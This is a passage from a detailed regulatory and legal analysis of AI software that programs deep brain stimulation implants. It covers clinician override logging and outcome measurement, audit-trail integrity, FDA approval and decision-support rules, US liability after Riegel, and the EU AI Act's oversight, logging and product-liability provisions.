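| Safe recommendations changed or rejected | 8 | 12 |
| Override rate | 30% | 30% |

Clinic A caught every unsafe recommendation and Clinic B caught none. Someone who saw only the override rate could not tell them apart.

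Adding outcomes to the logs would only partly show how well the program's recommendations work. Suppose that 21 of the 28 patients whose clinicians accepted the recommendation are better after three months. That 75% success rate covers only the recommendations that clinicians used unchanged. For the other 12 patients, the clinic can see how they did on the clinician's setting or the old one, but not how they would have done on the recommended one. The success rate for all 40 recommendations could therefore be anywhere from 52.5% (21 of 40), if all 12 unused settings would have failed, to 82.5% (33 of 40), if all 12 would have worked.

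The clinic can't fill this gap by assuming the other 12 would also have had a 75% success rate, because clinicians don't choose which recommendations to reject at random. They might reject one because the patient has recently fallen, already has slurred speech or has a poor brain recording. Such patients may do worse whatever setting they receive. If only one of the four patients with a rejected recommendation improved, rejecting recommendations would look harmful, even if the recommended settings would have made all four worse.

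The 28 patients might have improved just as much on the clinician's preferred setting, so their improvement doesn't prove that the program chose well, either. The clinic can recover some of the missing outcomes through blinded tests of both settings, but only when the rejected one is safe to try. A second clinician could review a random sample of accepted recommendations without knowing what the first one decided.

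Override rates are still useful as a warning. If clinicians rejected 4 of 40 recommendations before a software update and 14 of 40 after it, someone should find out why, starting with the recorded reasons. If most mentioned slurred speech, the new version might be underestimating that side effect. A small difference is weak evidence of a change, because with 4 rejections out of 40, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about 3% to 24%.

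### What DECIDE-AI asks for

In 2022, an international group of specialists published DECIDE-AI, a reporting guideline that covers this kind of information in early clinical studies of AI systems that support decisions. These are usually small studies in which clinicians first use a system on real patients, before any large trial.

DECIDE-AI asks researchers to report how far users agreed with the system, and to describe and explain cases in which users departed from its recommendations. Where relevant, researchers should also report cases in which a recommendation changed a user's mind. Other items cover the version of the system, how much people used it, any modifications during the study, and errors or harm.

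Researchers can't reconstruct changes of mind from a log of final decisions. If the software recommends 2.8 mA and the clinician programs 2.8 mA, the clinician may have already planned that setting or may have given up a plan for 2.5 mA. The sample record therefore includes the setting the clinician chose before seeing the recommendation, which auditors need to distinguish automation bias from genuine agreement.

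The Charité trial of StimFit reported what staff corrected and why, but it had no step in which clinicians accepted or rejected the program's suggestions, so it could not measure how often they would accept them. Physicians in the diabetes study did make that decision, but the study collected no figures on it.

The guideline does not set a target for agreement. It applies to published research, so a clinic that buys an approved product would have to choose to collect the same information, beyond any records the law requires.

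### Access, privacy and tampering

Clinics need a way to export the whole record in a documented format and view several visits together, because most could not build their own software to do this. Sisterson and colleagues received the brain recordings from NeuroPace every three months on an encrypted USB drive, and wrote a program to extract the rest of the data from the database's web pages every week. Percept's files are easier to export, but Oliveira and colleagues built their own software because they found the clinician's tablet poorly suited to comparing current and past data.

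The same data can reveal a lot about a patient's life. In Oliveira and colleagues' example, a drop in beta power at night showed when the patient was probably asleep, and the event log showed when the patient reported taking medication. Percept's export can remove identifying details, but someone who knows the patient might still recognise them from a detailed daily pattern. Oliveira and colleagues' software runs offline and keeps the files on the clinic's own computer. They acknowledge that a central database may be more useful in a hospital, though it needs stronger security. A sensible compromise would give the treating team and the patient full access, and give the manufacturer only what it needs to investigate faults. The system should log every time someone opens the record.

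Nobody should be able to rewrite an old entry without leaving a trace. If Dr A finds a mistake in the reason given on 3 March, the correction should be a new entry, dated and signed, and the original should remain. The same rule would prevent the problem with Percept's clock, because the system would keep the original time of each event and store the correction separately.

Software can make later changes to a log detectable by giving each entry a digital fingerprint calculated from its contents and the previous entry's fingerprint. If the clinic keeps a copy of the latest fingerprint elsewhere, changing an old entry means the fingerprints no longer match. This protects an entry only after it is recorded, so it would have preserved the false report that cycling was on. Clinicians could discover that error only by checking the stimulation itself.

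## United States: device approval, reporting and liability

Federal device law mainly governs the manufacturer of a DBS system, including what it can sell, what it can change afterwards and which problems it has to report. State law governs most claims that a clinician treated a patient carelessly. The clinician's power to reject a setting makes little difference to whether federal law treats the software as a medical device, but how the clinician used that power may be the main issue in a malpractice case.

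### Why switching on software needed approval

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. DBS implants are in class III, the highest, so the manufacturer normally needs premarket approval. To get it, the manufacturer must provide evidence giving reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective for its stated use. Medtronic first obtained approval for its DBS system in 1997, for tremor. Changes to an approved device that affect its safety or effectiveness generally need a supplement to the approval.

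The FDA reviewed adaptive stimulation as supplement 478 to premarket approval P960009. The feature required no physical change to the implants but let them change the dose automatically. *P960009 S478*, a copy of the FDA's database entry, lists the application as a "panel-track" supplement, a type for new uses and significant design changes that need substantial clinical data. Despite the name, the FDA's summary lists no recommendation from an outside panel. The FDA received the application in April 2024 and approved it ten months later.

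The FDA (2025) set continuing conditions in its letter approving the same DBS system for dystonia. The device is available only on prescription, and its labelling must specify the training or experience that practitioners need. Medtronic must also report each year how many devices it has sold, so that the FDA can judge how common adverse events are.

The dystonia approval did not cover adaptive stimulation. A clinician may still use an approved device for an unapproved purpose, because Congress has told the FDA not to interfere with that part of medical practice. Research systems such as UCSF's fall under separate rules for investigational devices.

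### What the FDA recommends for closed-loop control

The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) is non-binding guidance on devices that measure something in the body and adjust treatment automatically. Most of its examples are hospital machines such as ventilators and anaesthesia systems, and the FDA notes only that parts of it "may be applicable" to implanted neurostimulators. The guidance offers little on machine learning beyond advising manufacturers to describe the model, its training and its test data, and to discuss their plans with the agency.

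Much of the detail comes from IEC 60601-1-10, an international standard for closed-loop medical controllers. The FDA recommends following it or using an equivalent method. Under the standard, the manufacturer specifies how the controller should respond, such as how quickly it reaches its target and how far it overshoots. The manufacturer must also analyse disturbances that could disrupt the controller.

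The table compares the main recommendations with public information about BrainSense. It is not a test of compliance, since Medtronic's full application may contain more information.

| Feature | FDA recommendation | BrainSense adaptive DBS |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | Consider upper and lower limits, a limit on the total dose over time and a limit on how fast the dose changes | The clinician must set both amplitude limits and can change the ramp times; the FDA's list of main settings includes no limit on the total dose |
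| Fallback | A safe mode that starts when the device detects a fault and lets the user take over | The patient can pause to fixed stimulation; the FDA summary describes no automatic switch when the signal fades |
| Logging | Consider recording system variables, changes of mode, user inputs and the number of clinician interventions | The implant keeps 10-minute averages and events reported by the patient |
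| Display | Show the current and past mode and the dose delivered, and warn when the device nears its limits or cannot control its target | The clinician can view live data and the Timeline; Medtronic's short patient handbook lists no alert for a fading signal |

By the FDA's definition, BrainSense's pause is a manual override rather than a fallback mode, because a person has to trigger it.

The FDA's example of a useful warning is one triggered when a device has delivered its maximum dose for longer than expected without reaching its target. Stecher described stimulation stuck at its minimum, so a warning limited to the maximum dose would not have helped him.

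A controller that works well can mask a patient's decline. The FDA warns that a device may keep a measurement steady by changing the dose, so that the usual alarm never sounds. In DBS, a clinician might see normal beta power and not notice that the implant now needs much more current to maintain it. Displaying the stimulation amplitude next to beta power would make this easier to spot.

IEC 60601-1-10 also covers the user's "mental model", or how the user thinks the device works. According to Marks and colleagues, the designer must ensure that the interface shows the controller's state, mode and intent in a way that matches this model. A patient might reasonably think that adaptive stimulation increases whenever symptoms get worse, so a good display would make clear that stimulation follows beta power instead.

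### Four ways people can fail as supervisors

The FDA asks manufacturers to consider four hazards that arise when a person supervises an automatic device. The DBS examples below are invented, except the cycling error, which comes from Medtronic's 2021 safety notice.

| Hazard | Meaning | DBS example |
|---|---|---|
| Complacency | Monitoring the device less often or less carefully because it seems reliable | After several uneventful visits, a clinician stops checking the Timeline |
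| Loss of situational awareness | Knowing less about the patient or device because the device makes the decisions | Nobody realises that the amplitude has been at its minimum for two weeks |
| Automation bias | Believing the device's information without verifying it | A clinician trusts a report that cycling is on when stimulation is continuous |
| Skill degradation | Losing the ability to make and carry out decisions that the device now handles | A clinician struggles to choose a fixed amplitude when adaptation has to stop |

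An alert could help with the stuck amplitude, but a clinician who has lost programming skills needs practice. The FDA suggests simulating automation failures during training. It also recommends collecting data during real use, because some of these errors are hard to predict.

If the labelling relies on a user to recognise danger and intervene, the manufacturer should provide test results showing that this is an adequate safeguard. This recommendation is directly relevant to the pause function. Medtronic's labelling rules out DBS for patients who cannot operate the patient device and have nobody to help them, but this restriction does not address whether the user can recognise when to pause.

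### Does a clinician's review take software outside device law?

In 2016 Congress excluded clinical decision support software from the legal definition of a device if it meets four criteria. The FDA interprets these criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The table applies them to a program that recommends a single DBS setting from scans or brain signals.

| To fall outside device law, the software must… | Does the DBS program qualify? |
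|---|---|
| Not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a measuring system | No. StimFit analyses MRI and CT scans, and other programs analyse local field potentials |
| Display, analyse or print medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines | No, on the FDA's reading, because scans and continuous signals fall outside this category |
| Support or provide recommendations to a health professional | Probably not, because the FDA treats a specific treatment output as a directive |
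| Let the professional independently review the basis of the recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software | Possibly, depending on what the manufacturer explains |

Software that fails even one criterion is regulated as a device, so careful review by a clinician does not exempt this program. The FDA's closest example is software that uses CT or MRI scans to create a radiation treatment plan for a clinician to review. The agency considers it a device that fails the first three criteria. The comparison is an inference because the guidance has no DBS programming example, but the statute itself excludes software that analyses images or signals from the exemption.

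A program that used only a clinician's typed ratings from a monopolar review would be harder to classify. It would analyse no scan or continuous signal, and the FDA generally treats separate measurements at a visit as medical information. If the program ranked several settings and explained its inputs, method, training data and test results in plain language, it might meet all four criteria and not count as a device. Adding the finger sensor from CLOVER-DBS would probably make it a device.

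Even the simpler program might be regulated, because Congress withheld the exclusion from software that meets the legal criteria for class III. A developer could argue that a ranked list is only advice, while the FDA could answer that the advice determines how a high-risk implant stimulates the brain. The guidance does not settle which argument holds for DBS.

The FDA revised its guidance on clinical decision support software twice in January 2026. The first revision, on 6 January, replaced the 2022 version. Critics, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, had accused that version of adding conditions without a clear basis in the statute, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). Gonzalez and Newberger note in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) that the FDA did not seek public comment,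 which is unusual for changes of this size. The second revision, on 29 January, corrected leftover wording.

Under the new policy, the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that recommends a single option, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This is unlikely to help DBS developers. Experts and algorithms often find different settings that work about equally well, so developers could rarely show that only one was appropriate. In their webinar *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, Faruq and Deoras (2026) also give examples of software that the policy no longer covers once it analyses scans.

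The revision also moved time pressure from the third criterion to the fourth, because a clinician who must act urgently has no time to check the basis of a recommendation. A routine programming visit would usually allow enough time, though a clinician with many patients waiting might not have it.

Not every program that counts as a device needs premarket approval. Many moderate-risk devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance, in which the manufacturer shows that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The route also affects who can sue the manufacturer.

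### Changes agreed in advance

Developers of machine learning software may want to update it often. Since 2022, federal law has allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan, which lets a manufacturer make specified changes without a new supplement. In its guidance on AI-enabled software, the FDA recommends that the plan describe the changes, how the manufacturer will test and release them, and their likely benefits and risks.

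Suppose the FDA has approved an adaptive controller for Parkinson's disease that uses a trained filter to remove movement artifacts.

- **Permitted:** The manufacturer retrains the filter on more recordings. The plan names this change and sets the test in advance, and the new version passes. The control rule, the clinician's limits and the intended patients stay the same.
- **Excluded:** The manufacturer offers the controller for dystonia. This is a new use in a disease that may respond to stimulation over weeks or months, so it needs new clinical evidence and a supplement.

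If the retrained filter failed its test and the manufacturer released it anyway, the plan would not cover the release. The FDA warns in its letter that a manufacturer generally needs a supplement if it departs from its plan in a way that could affect safety or effectiveness. Without one, the device would be legally "adulterated" and "misbranded".

The dystonia approval included such a plan, but the letter does not describe the changes it allows. The FDA's summary of the approval mentions only changes to the labelling. The plan is therefore not evidence that Medtronic can retrain the adaptive controller.

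A clinician who changes a patient's thresholds does not need a change control plan, because adjustable thresholds are part of the approved device. But if software wrote a new control rule for each patient, the manufacturer would need approval for the method that produces the rules.

### Who reports a problem, and who keeps the record

An ordinary override does not have to be reported to the FDA. If software recommends 2.8 mA and the clinician chooses 2.6 mA because the patient's speech becomes less clear, the clinician is adjusting treatment. The duty to report depends on what happened to the patient or the device.

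A manufacturer has 30 calendar days to report information that reasonably suggests its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. The same deadline applies to a malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury if it recurred. The information can come from any source, according to the FDA's letter. A hospital has 10 working days to report a device-related death to the FDA and the manufacturer, or a device-related serious injury to the manufacturer. Physicians' offices are exempt, though doctors and patients can report problems voluntarily.

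Suppose a patient falls, breaks a hip and needs surgery, and the stimulation may have contributed to the fall. The hospital and the manufacturer would probably have to report the injury, even if the clinician had overridden the software shortly before. Clinician error would not remove this duty, because the reporting rules include events caused by user error.

| Record | Who keeps it | Does an ordinary override belong in it? |
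|---|---|---|
| Adverse event reports | Manufacturers and hospitals submit them and keep supporting files | No, unless it is part of a reportable event |
| Quality records | The manufacturer keeps records of design changes, complaints and corrections | Usually not, unless someone complains to the manufacturer about the device |
| Electronic records under Part 11 of the FDA's regulations | Whoever must keep the record under another FDA rule, such as a manufacturer or trial investigator | Only if that other rule requires it, as it might in a trial |
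| The patient's chart | The clinic or hospital | The new setting does, and the reason should |

On 2 February 2026, the FDA incorporated the international standard ISO 13485 into its quality rules. The FDA considers the new requirements substantially similar to the old ones. The rules govern the manufacturer's internal processes and do not require a clinic to count how often it rejects AI recommendations.

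Part 11 sets standards for electronic records that other FDA rules require. The standards include time-stamped audit trails that preserve earlier entries. Part 11 doesn't apply to a patient's chart merely because the chart is electronic. State law, hospital standards and federal privacy rules govern most of what happens to the chart. A clinic that wants the detailed record of recommendations and reasons described earlier would mostly have to create it voluntarily.

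A manufacturer whose data from many clinics showed a sudden rise in overrides might need to investigate a possible malfunction, but the rules do not set an override rate at which it must file a report.

### What *Riegel v. Medtronic* blocks

In 1996, a doctor treating Charles Riegel inflated a Medtronic balloon catheter beyond its rated pressure in a badly diseased artery. The catheter burst, and Riegel needed emergency bypass surgery. He and his wife sued Medtronic under New York law, arguing among other things that the company had negligently designed and labelled the catheter.

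The US Supreme Court ruled for Medtronic in 2008 by eight votes to one. Federal law bars states from imposing safety or effectiveness requirements on a device that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. The Court found that premarket approval creates federal requirements specific to the device, because the manufacturer must make it almost exactly as approved. It also found that a negligence or strict liability claim can impose a state requirement, since a jury could hold the manufacturer liable for not using a different design or warning.

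Suppose a patient with an adaptive implant falls after spending weeks at the minimum amplitude. The possible claims would fare differently.

| The patient's claim | Likely position after *Riegel* |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer should have added an alert for a fading signal | Federal law probably bars it if the FDA approved the design without one |
| The implant's software did not match the approved version | It may proceed if state law imposes a matching duty and the mismatch caused the injury |
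| The manufacturer did not tell the FDA about similar injuries | Courts disagree |
| The manufacturer deceived the FDA to win approval | Federal law bars it as a separate claim under *Buckman* (2001), an earlier Supreme Court decision |
| The clinician set the lower limit carelessly | *Riegel* does not bar it, because the claim concerns the clinician's care |

The main exception is a "parallel" claim, in which the state duty matches a federal one. These claims can be hard to win because the patient must identify a federal violation, link it to the injury and rely on a duty that exists under state law. In *Stengel v. Medtronic* (2013), a federal appeals court in the western United States allowed a claim that the company had failed to report pain pump problems to the FDA. Another federal appeals court rejected a similar theory about a hip implant in *Mink v. Smith & Nephew* (2017). A DBS patient's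 chances could therefore depend on where the case is heard.

*Riegel* gives much less protection to devices cleared through the 510(k) process. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court allowed claims over a 510(k)-cleared pacemaker lead because the FDA had mainly checked whether the lead was equivalent to an older device. The maker of a cleared programming tool could therefore face a design claim that the maker of an approved implant would avoid.

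A DBS system might combine an approved implant with a cleared program that supplies its settings. In *Shuker v. Smith & Nephew* (2018), a federal appeals court considered the parts of a hip implant separately because they had reached the market by different routes. A court could treat the DBS implant and program the same way, but that is an argument by analogy. It is also unclear how *Riegel* applies to software changed under a predetermined plan. The manufacturer would argue that the FDA approved the plan, and the patient would argue that the agency never reviewed the version that caused the harm.

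### What this may mean for clinicians

*Riegel* does not protect clinicians from malpractice claims. A patient generally has to show that the clinician failed to provide reasonable care and that this caused an injury. Whether the clinician accepted or rejected the AI's recommendation does not by itself settle whether the care was reasonable. A court would usually hear from experts about what a reasonable clinician would have done with the same patient and information.

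Barring claims against manufacturers gives patients a reason to sue clinicians and hospitals instead, as some lawyers argue, but a patient would still have to prove that the care was inadequate. That would be hard if the clinician chose sensible limits, explained the pause function and responded promptly to a reported fall. Some injured patients may therefore have no successful claim against anyone.

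The manufacturer may also face claims over its staff's advice, since company representatives sometimes help with programming. In *Medtronic v. Malander* (2013), an Indiana appeals court allowed a claim over advice that Medtronic staff gave during an operation on a patient with an implanted defibrillator. The claim concerned advice about one patient rather than the device's approved design. The decision does not bind courts in other states, but it gives clinics good reason to record who suggested a DBS setting as well as who approved it.

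That record could help or hurt the clinician. A note that 2.8 mA caused slurred speech would help explain why the clinician rejected it. A log showing that the clinician opened three warnings about a stuck amplitude and did nothing would help the patient. Leaving out the reasons is also risky, because the clinician may have to reconstruct them years later from a list of settings.

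## European Union: human oversight and record-keeping duties

The EU's AI Act comes closer than US device law to requiring a record of what DBS software proposed and how people responded. Manufacturers of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk must build in automatic logs and a way for people to override the system. Hospitals must assign competent people to oversee the system and must keep the logs. These duties cover only some DBS software, and for medical devices they start in August 2028. The EU's new product liability rules start on 9 December 2026 and cover software whether or not it is AI.

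### When DBS software is high-risk

The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) puts active implants, including DBS stimulators, in class III, its highest risk class. The AI Act has a separate "high-risk" classification and applies only to products that contain AI, so it does not cover a conventional stimulator that runs at fixed settings without AI. People often confuse the two classifications and describe DBS as "high-risk" under the AI Act.

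The official guidance on how the two laws fit together, MDCG 2025-6, comes from the EU's AI Board and its Medical Device Coordination Group. It isn't legally binding. According to MDCG (2025), AI in a medical device is high-risk if it meets two conditions:

1. The AI system is itself a medical device, or is a safety component of one.
2. The MDR requires an independent testing organisation, called a notified body, to assess the device.

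DBS software will usually meet the second condition, which covers every device in class IIa or above. Under the MDR, software that controls or directly influences an active implant is in class III, and software that only informs treatment decisions is in at least class IIa.

Whether the software counts as AI is harder to determine. The Act defines an AI system as one that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as recommendations or decisions. Its preamble excludes systems that automatically carry out rules written entirely by people. The table applies this test to systems described earlier, as if a company sold them in the EU. MDCG gives no DBS examples, so the table's classifications are interpretations.

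| System | Is it AI under the Act? | Is it high-risk? |
|---|---|---|
| BrainSense dual-threshold control | Probably not, because engineers wrote the rule and a clinician sets the thresholds | Probably not |
| StimFit | Probably, because it predicts benefits and side effects from models fitted to earlier patients' data | Probably |
| The UCSF movement decoder | Probably, because software learned its weights from recordings | Probably |
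| Bayesian optimisation for tremor | Unclear, because the Commission's guidelines exclude some established optimisation methods | Depends on the first answer |

The UCSF decoder stops learning before it reaches the implant. This does not exclude it from the definition, which says that systems "may" adapt after deployment but does not require them to.

If a hospital makes a device, including software, and uses it only in-house, the MDR can exempt the device from assessment by a notified body, so MDCG does not consider the AI in it high-risk. The exemption has conditions, including that no equivalent product on the market meets the patients' needs. A hospital could therefore use its own recommendation program without the logging duties that a company selling the same program would have.

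### What applies in December 2026

The AI Act's high-risk rules were originally due to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them by a year. It took effect on 27 July 2026, so the 2027 dates in the MDCG guidance are outdated.

| Rule | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Medical Device Regulation | Applies now, although manufacturers can sell some older models under transitional rules |
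| Duty to support staff's AI literacy | Applies now to any clinic that uses AI, but does not require a particular level of knowledge |
| Logging, oversight and deployer duties for high-risk AI in devices | Adopted; apply from 2 August 2028 |
| Removing medical devices from the direct scope of those duties | Proposed, not law |
| Product Liability Directive | Adopted; covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 |

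The Omnibus also lets a manufacturer keep selling a learned controller without meeting the high-risk rules if it sells one unit of that model before 2 August 2028. This exemption lasts until the manufacturer significantly changes the design. MDCG had interpreted the original Act as counting each implant separately. Under the new rule, a patient could receive a new implant in 2032 that has none of the logs the Act requires. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but the text leaves unclear whether a public hospital counts as a public authority.

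Retraining a controller could end this protection if it significantly changes the design. According to the MDCG, once a system has been assessed under the Act, changes do not require a new assessment if the manufacturer specified them in advance and the notified body checked them. This resembles the FDA's predetermined change control plan.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules* (2025) would revise the MDR and take medical devices out of the AI Act's high-risk rules by changing the list of product laws attached to the Act. According to the law firm Gleiss Lutz's *Healthcare and Life Sciences*, most of the Act would no longer apply directly to medical devices, but the Commission would have to take its high-risk requirements into account when writing detailed device rules. Medical Device Network reported that Parliament voted for the same change in March 2026,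 during the Omnibus negotiations. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, dropped it from the Omnibus in May.

The idea is still under consideration in the separate revision of the MDR. Parliament's health committee kept most of the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The full Parliament was due to vote in December, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026). The Council reached a political agreement on 8 December, according to Chronicle.lu's *Luxembourg Welcomes Agreement on Medical Device Regulations at EPSCO* (2026). This agreement is a negotiating position, and the 2028 date stands until Parliament and the Council adopt the same text.

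### One recommendation and one adjustment

The AI Act divides its duties between the "provider", here the manufacturer, and the "deployer", which would normally be the clinic or hospital.

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, monitor the system in use and trace how it worked. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly and stay alert to automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to stop it in a safe state. Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and monitor the system.

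The table applies these duties to two invented cases. In the first, described earlier, Dr A reduces a recommended amplitude of 2.8 mA to 2.6 mA because the patient's speech is unclear. In the second, a learned controller raises the amplitude from 2.4 to 2.6 mA at 14:10 while the patient is at home.

| Duty | The recommendation | The automatic adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer: logs | Record the time, software version, inputs and proposed 2.8 mA | Record the time, controller version, signal reading and new amplitude |
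| Manufacturer: oversight | Show Dr A the program's limitations and let Dr A change or reject the setting | Keep the controller within the clinician's limits, show how it has behaved and provide a safe way to stop it |
| Clinic: people | Assign a clinician who can program DBS and has the authority to refuse | Assign a clinician to review the logs and arrange for someone to respond between visits |
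| Clinic: inputs it controls | Check that the scan or symptom scores are suitable | Choose a usable signal during setup |
| Clinic: monitoring | Tell the manufacturer if the program keeps underestimating speech problems | If the controller may be unsafe, suspend it and inform the manufacturer and the authority |
| Both: retention | Keep the logs under their control for at least six months | The same, which may mean downloading them before the implant overwrites them |

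Article 12 does not expressly require the log to include Dr A's choice of 2.6 mA or the reason for it. The Act lists log contents in detail only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. A clinic that wants to know why Dr A disagreed would have to ask Dr A for the reason.

The log for the automatic adjustment needs more detail than Percept's 10-minute averages, which can hide brief rises in amplitude. If a learned controller ran on an implant that overwrote its log after 60 days, as the Percept PC does, someone would also have to download the data at least every 60 days to keep a continuous six-month record.

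The Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on AI in fields such as employment and credit. Patients do not have this right when an AI system is classed as high-risk only because it is a medical device.

### Overriding a device that acts many times an hour

If an automatic controller changed the amplitude 20 times an hour for 16 hours a day, it would make 320 changes a day, or 28,800 in the 90 days between two visits. Nobody could approve each one, and by the time a clinician saw a change in a log, the patient would already have received the stimulation.

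Article 14 does not demand approval of every change. It requires oversight that is proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the circumstances of use. For adaptive DBS, each power would have to work at a different level:

- **Disregard:** The clinician decides not to use adaptive stimulation for this patient, or leaves it off for part of the treatment.
- **Override:** The clinician narrows the amplitude limits or replaces the control rule, which affects thousands of later changes at once.
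- **Reverse:** The clinician restores an earlier version of the settings. This cannot undo stimulation the patient has already received.
- **Stop:** The patient or clinician halts the adaptation, and the implant delivers a fixed amplitude that the clinician has tested.

Stimulation should normally continue when the adaptation is stopped. MDCG warns that a highly autonomous surgical system should not let a person interrupt a critical part of an operation if this would put the patient at risk. The same reasoning applies to DBS, because some patients become stiff and unable to move without adequate stimulation.

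MDCG also treats human oversight as a way to control risk, and it ranks such measures. The manufacturer should first make the design as safe as possible, then add protective measures such as alarms, and only then rely on information for the user. By that standard, a pause button and a leaflet would be a weak safeguard against a fading brain signal if the implant could detect the fading and switch to fixed stimulation, or at least raise an alert.

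It is also unclear who oversees the system when the patient is at home. A patient who uses an implant for personal reasons is a "user" under the MDR but not a "deployer" under the AI Act, so the clinic's duties do not pass to the patient. Yet the patient may be the only person able to pause the adaptation at night. A clinic could reasonably rely on patients to do this if it trains them and gives them a number to call, but it would be harder to justify relying on them to recognize that the controller had caused a week of slowness.

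### What changes for injured patients

The Product Liability Directive lets people claim compensation for injuries caused by defective products without proving that the manufacturer was careless. The new version expressly includes software. It applies to both fixed-threshold and learned controllers, so the difficult question of what counts as AI matters much less.

Each member state must put the directive into national law. The new rules cover products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, while older products generally remain under the previous directive. An older implant could come under the new rules if a later software update substantially modifies it, because under the directive's preamble the modified product counts as newly supplied.

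The patient still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but the directive makes this easier. If the patient shows enough facts to make the claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and protect trade secrets. It can also require the manufacturer to present complicated data understandably.

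Under the directive, a regulator's or notified body's approval of a design gives the manufacturer no general protection from liability, unlike under *Riegel* in the United States. If a defect contributed to the injury, a clinician's mistake does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient, although the manufacturer may be able to recover some of the money from the clinic. National law still governs claims that a clinician was negligent. The Commission proposed separate EU rules on fault-based claims involving AI but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

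A hospital that makes its own software may be liable as a manufacturer, even if the AI Act doesn't treat the software as high-risk. In *Veedfald* (2001), a case under the old Product Liability Directive, the EU's Court of Justice held that a publicly funded hospital could be liable for a defective fluid it had made for a kidney transplant. Courts have not tested whether the same applies to DBS software made by a hospital, but public funding alone would probably not protect the hospital.

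### When the log is missing

Suppose a patient receives a new adaptive implant in January 2027. After several weeks of unusually slow movement, the patient falls on 1 March and breaks a hip. The implant stores 60 days of data, and nobody downloads them. By the time the patient contacts a lawyer in June, the implant no longer holds the data from the weeks before the fall.

The directive allows a court to presume in several situations that the product was defective or that the defect caused the injury. A missing log affects each situation differently.

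| Reason for the presumption | How the missing log matters |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence | Helps the patient if the manufacturer has a copy and withholds it, but probably not if the only copy was in the implant |
| The product breaches a safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of injury | Could help if the law required the log, though the manufacturer might argue that logging rules are for tracing faults and do not prevent falls |
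| An obvious malfunction caused the injury during foreseeable use | Usually hurts the patient, because the log might have been the best proof of the malfunction |
| The case is so complex that proof is excessively difficult | May help show the difficulty, but the patient must still show that a defect or its link to the injury is likely |

In this example, the AI Act's logging duty would not help the patient because it does not yet apply, and it probably never will if the controller uses a fixed rule. The patient could still rely on the MDR, which requires energy-supplying devices to prevent or indicate a dangerously inadequate dose. A diary of falls, the settings stored in the implant and a new test of the brain signal might be enough to make the claim plausible.

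The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions, but it also needs evidence. A complete log might show that the implant was delivering 2.8 mA when the patient fell, in which case something else probably caused the fall.

The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is shorter than the time patients have to sue. They generally have three years after they learn of the injury, the defect and who is responsible. The right to compensation usually ends ten years after the product reached the market, or after 25 years for some injuries that take a long time to appear. A clinic that deletes its logs after six months could therefore comply with the minimum and still lose data that matter in a later case. It would be safer to keep the main treatment record for as long as the rest of the patient's chart, subject to data protection law, and to preserve the detailed data immediately after a serious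 fall.

### Do the duties duplicate device law?

The case for the AI Act's duties is that device law was not written with AI in mind. The MDR covers software risks, but MDCG notes that it does not explicitly address those specific to AI. The Omnibus lists some of these, including bias, unpredictable behaviour and a lack of transparency. In DBS, for example, a decoder might lose accuracy when a patient's medication changes, and detailed logs would make that failure easier to find.

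Manufacturers object that they already have to manage risks, document their designs, test usability and monitor products after sale. Experts at a conference in Barcelona called for a more streamlined framework for AI in healthcare products, according to RAPS's *Experts call for streamlined EU AI framework, urge greater literacy*. Raposo (2026) argues more broadly in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act overregulates high-risk AI, and that the Omnibus postponed this problem without fixing it. By contrast, TÜV-Verband warns in *Medizinprodukte* that the Council's position on the MDR would weaken safety requirements for AI. The association represents testing organisations, which have a commercial interest in independent testing.

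To limit duplication, the current law already lets manufacturers combine the documentation for both laws and go through a single assessment procedure. The Omnibus also requires the Commission to specify by August 2027 where equivalent device rules can replace parts of the AI Act. Those parts include Articles 12 and 14 but not Article 26, so the clinic's duties to assign competent people and monitor the system would remain. However, the clinic's duty to keep logs would have little effect if the manufacturer no longer had to produce them.

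The objection is most persuasive for risk management and quality systems, where the two laws require similar work, and weaker for logs. MDCG explains that traceability under the MDR mainly concerns identifying devices and tracking them through the supply chain and their lifetime, whereas Article 12 concerns what the system did. For example, a serial number can identify the implant a patient received, but it can't show why the implant's amplitude rose at a particular time.

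The bigger weakness for DBS is that the logging duty depends on whether the software counts as AI. A program whose recommendations a clinician checks would probably have to keep logs under the Act, while a fixed-threshold controller that changes stimulation all day probably would not. A logging rule in device law for every implant that adjusts its own dose would protect patients more consistently. If the EU does move medical devices out of the AI Act's direct scope, it should add such a rule to the MDR at the same time.
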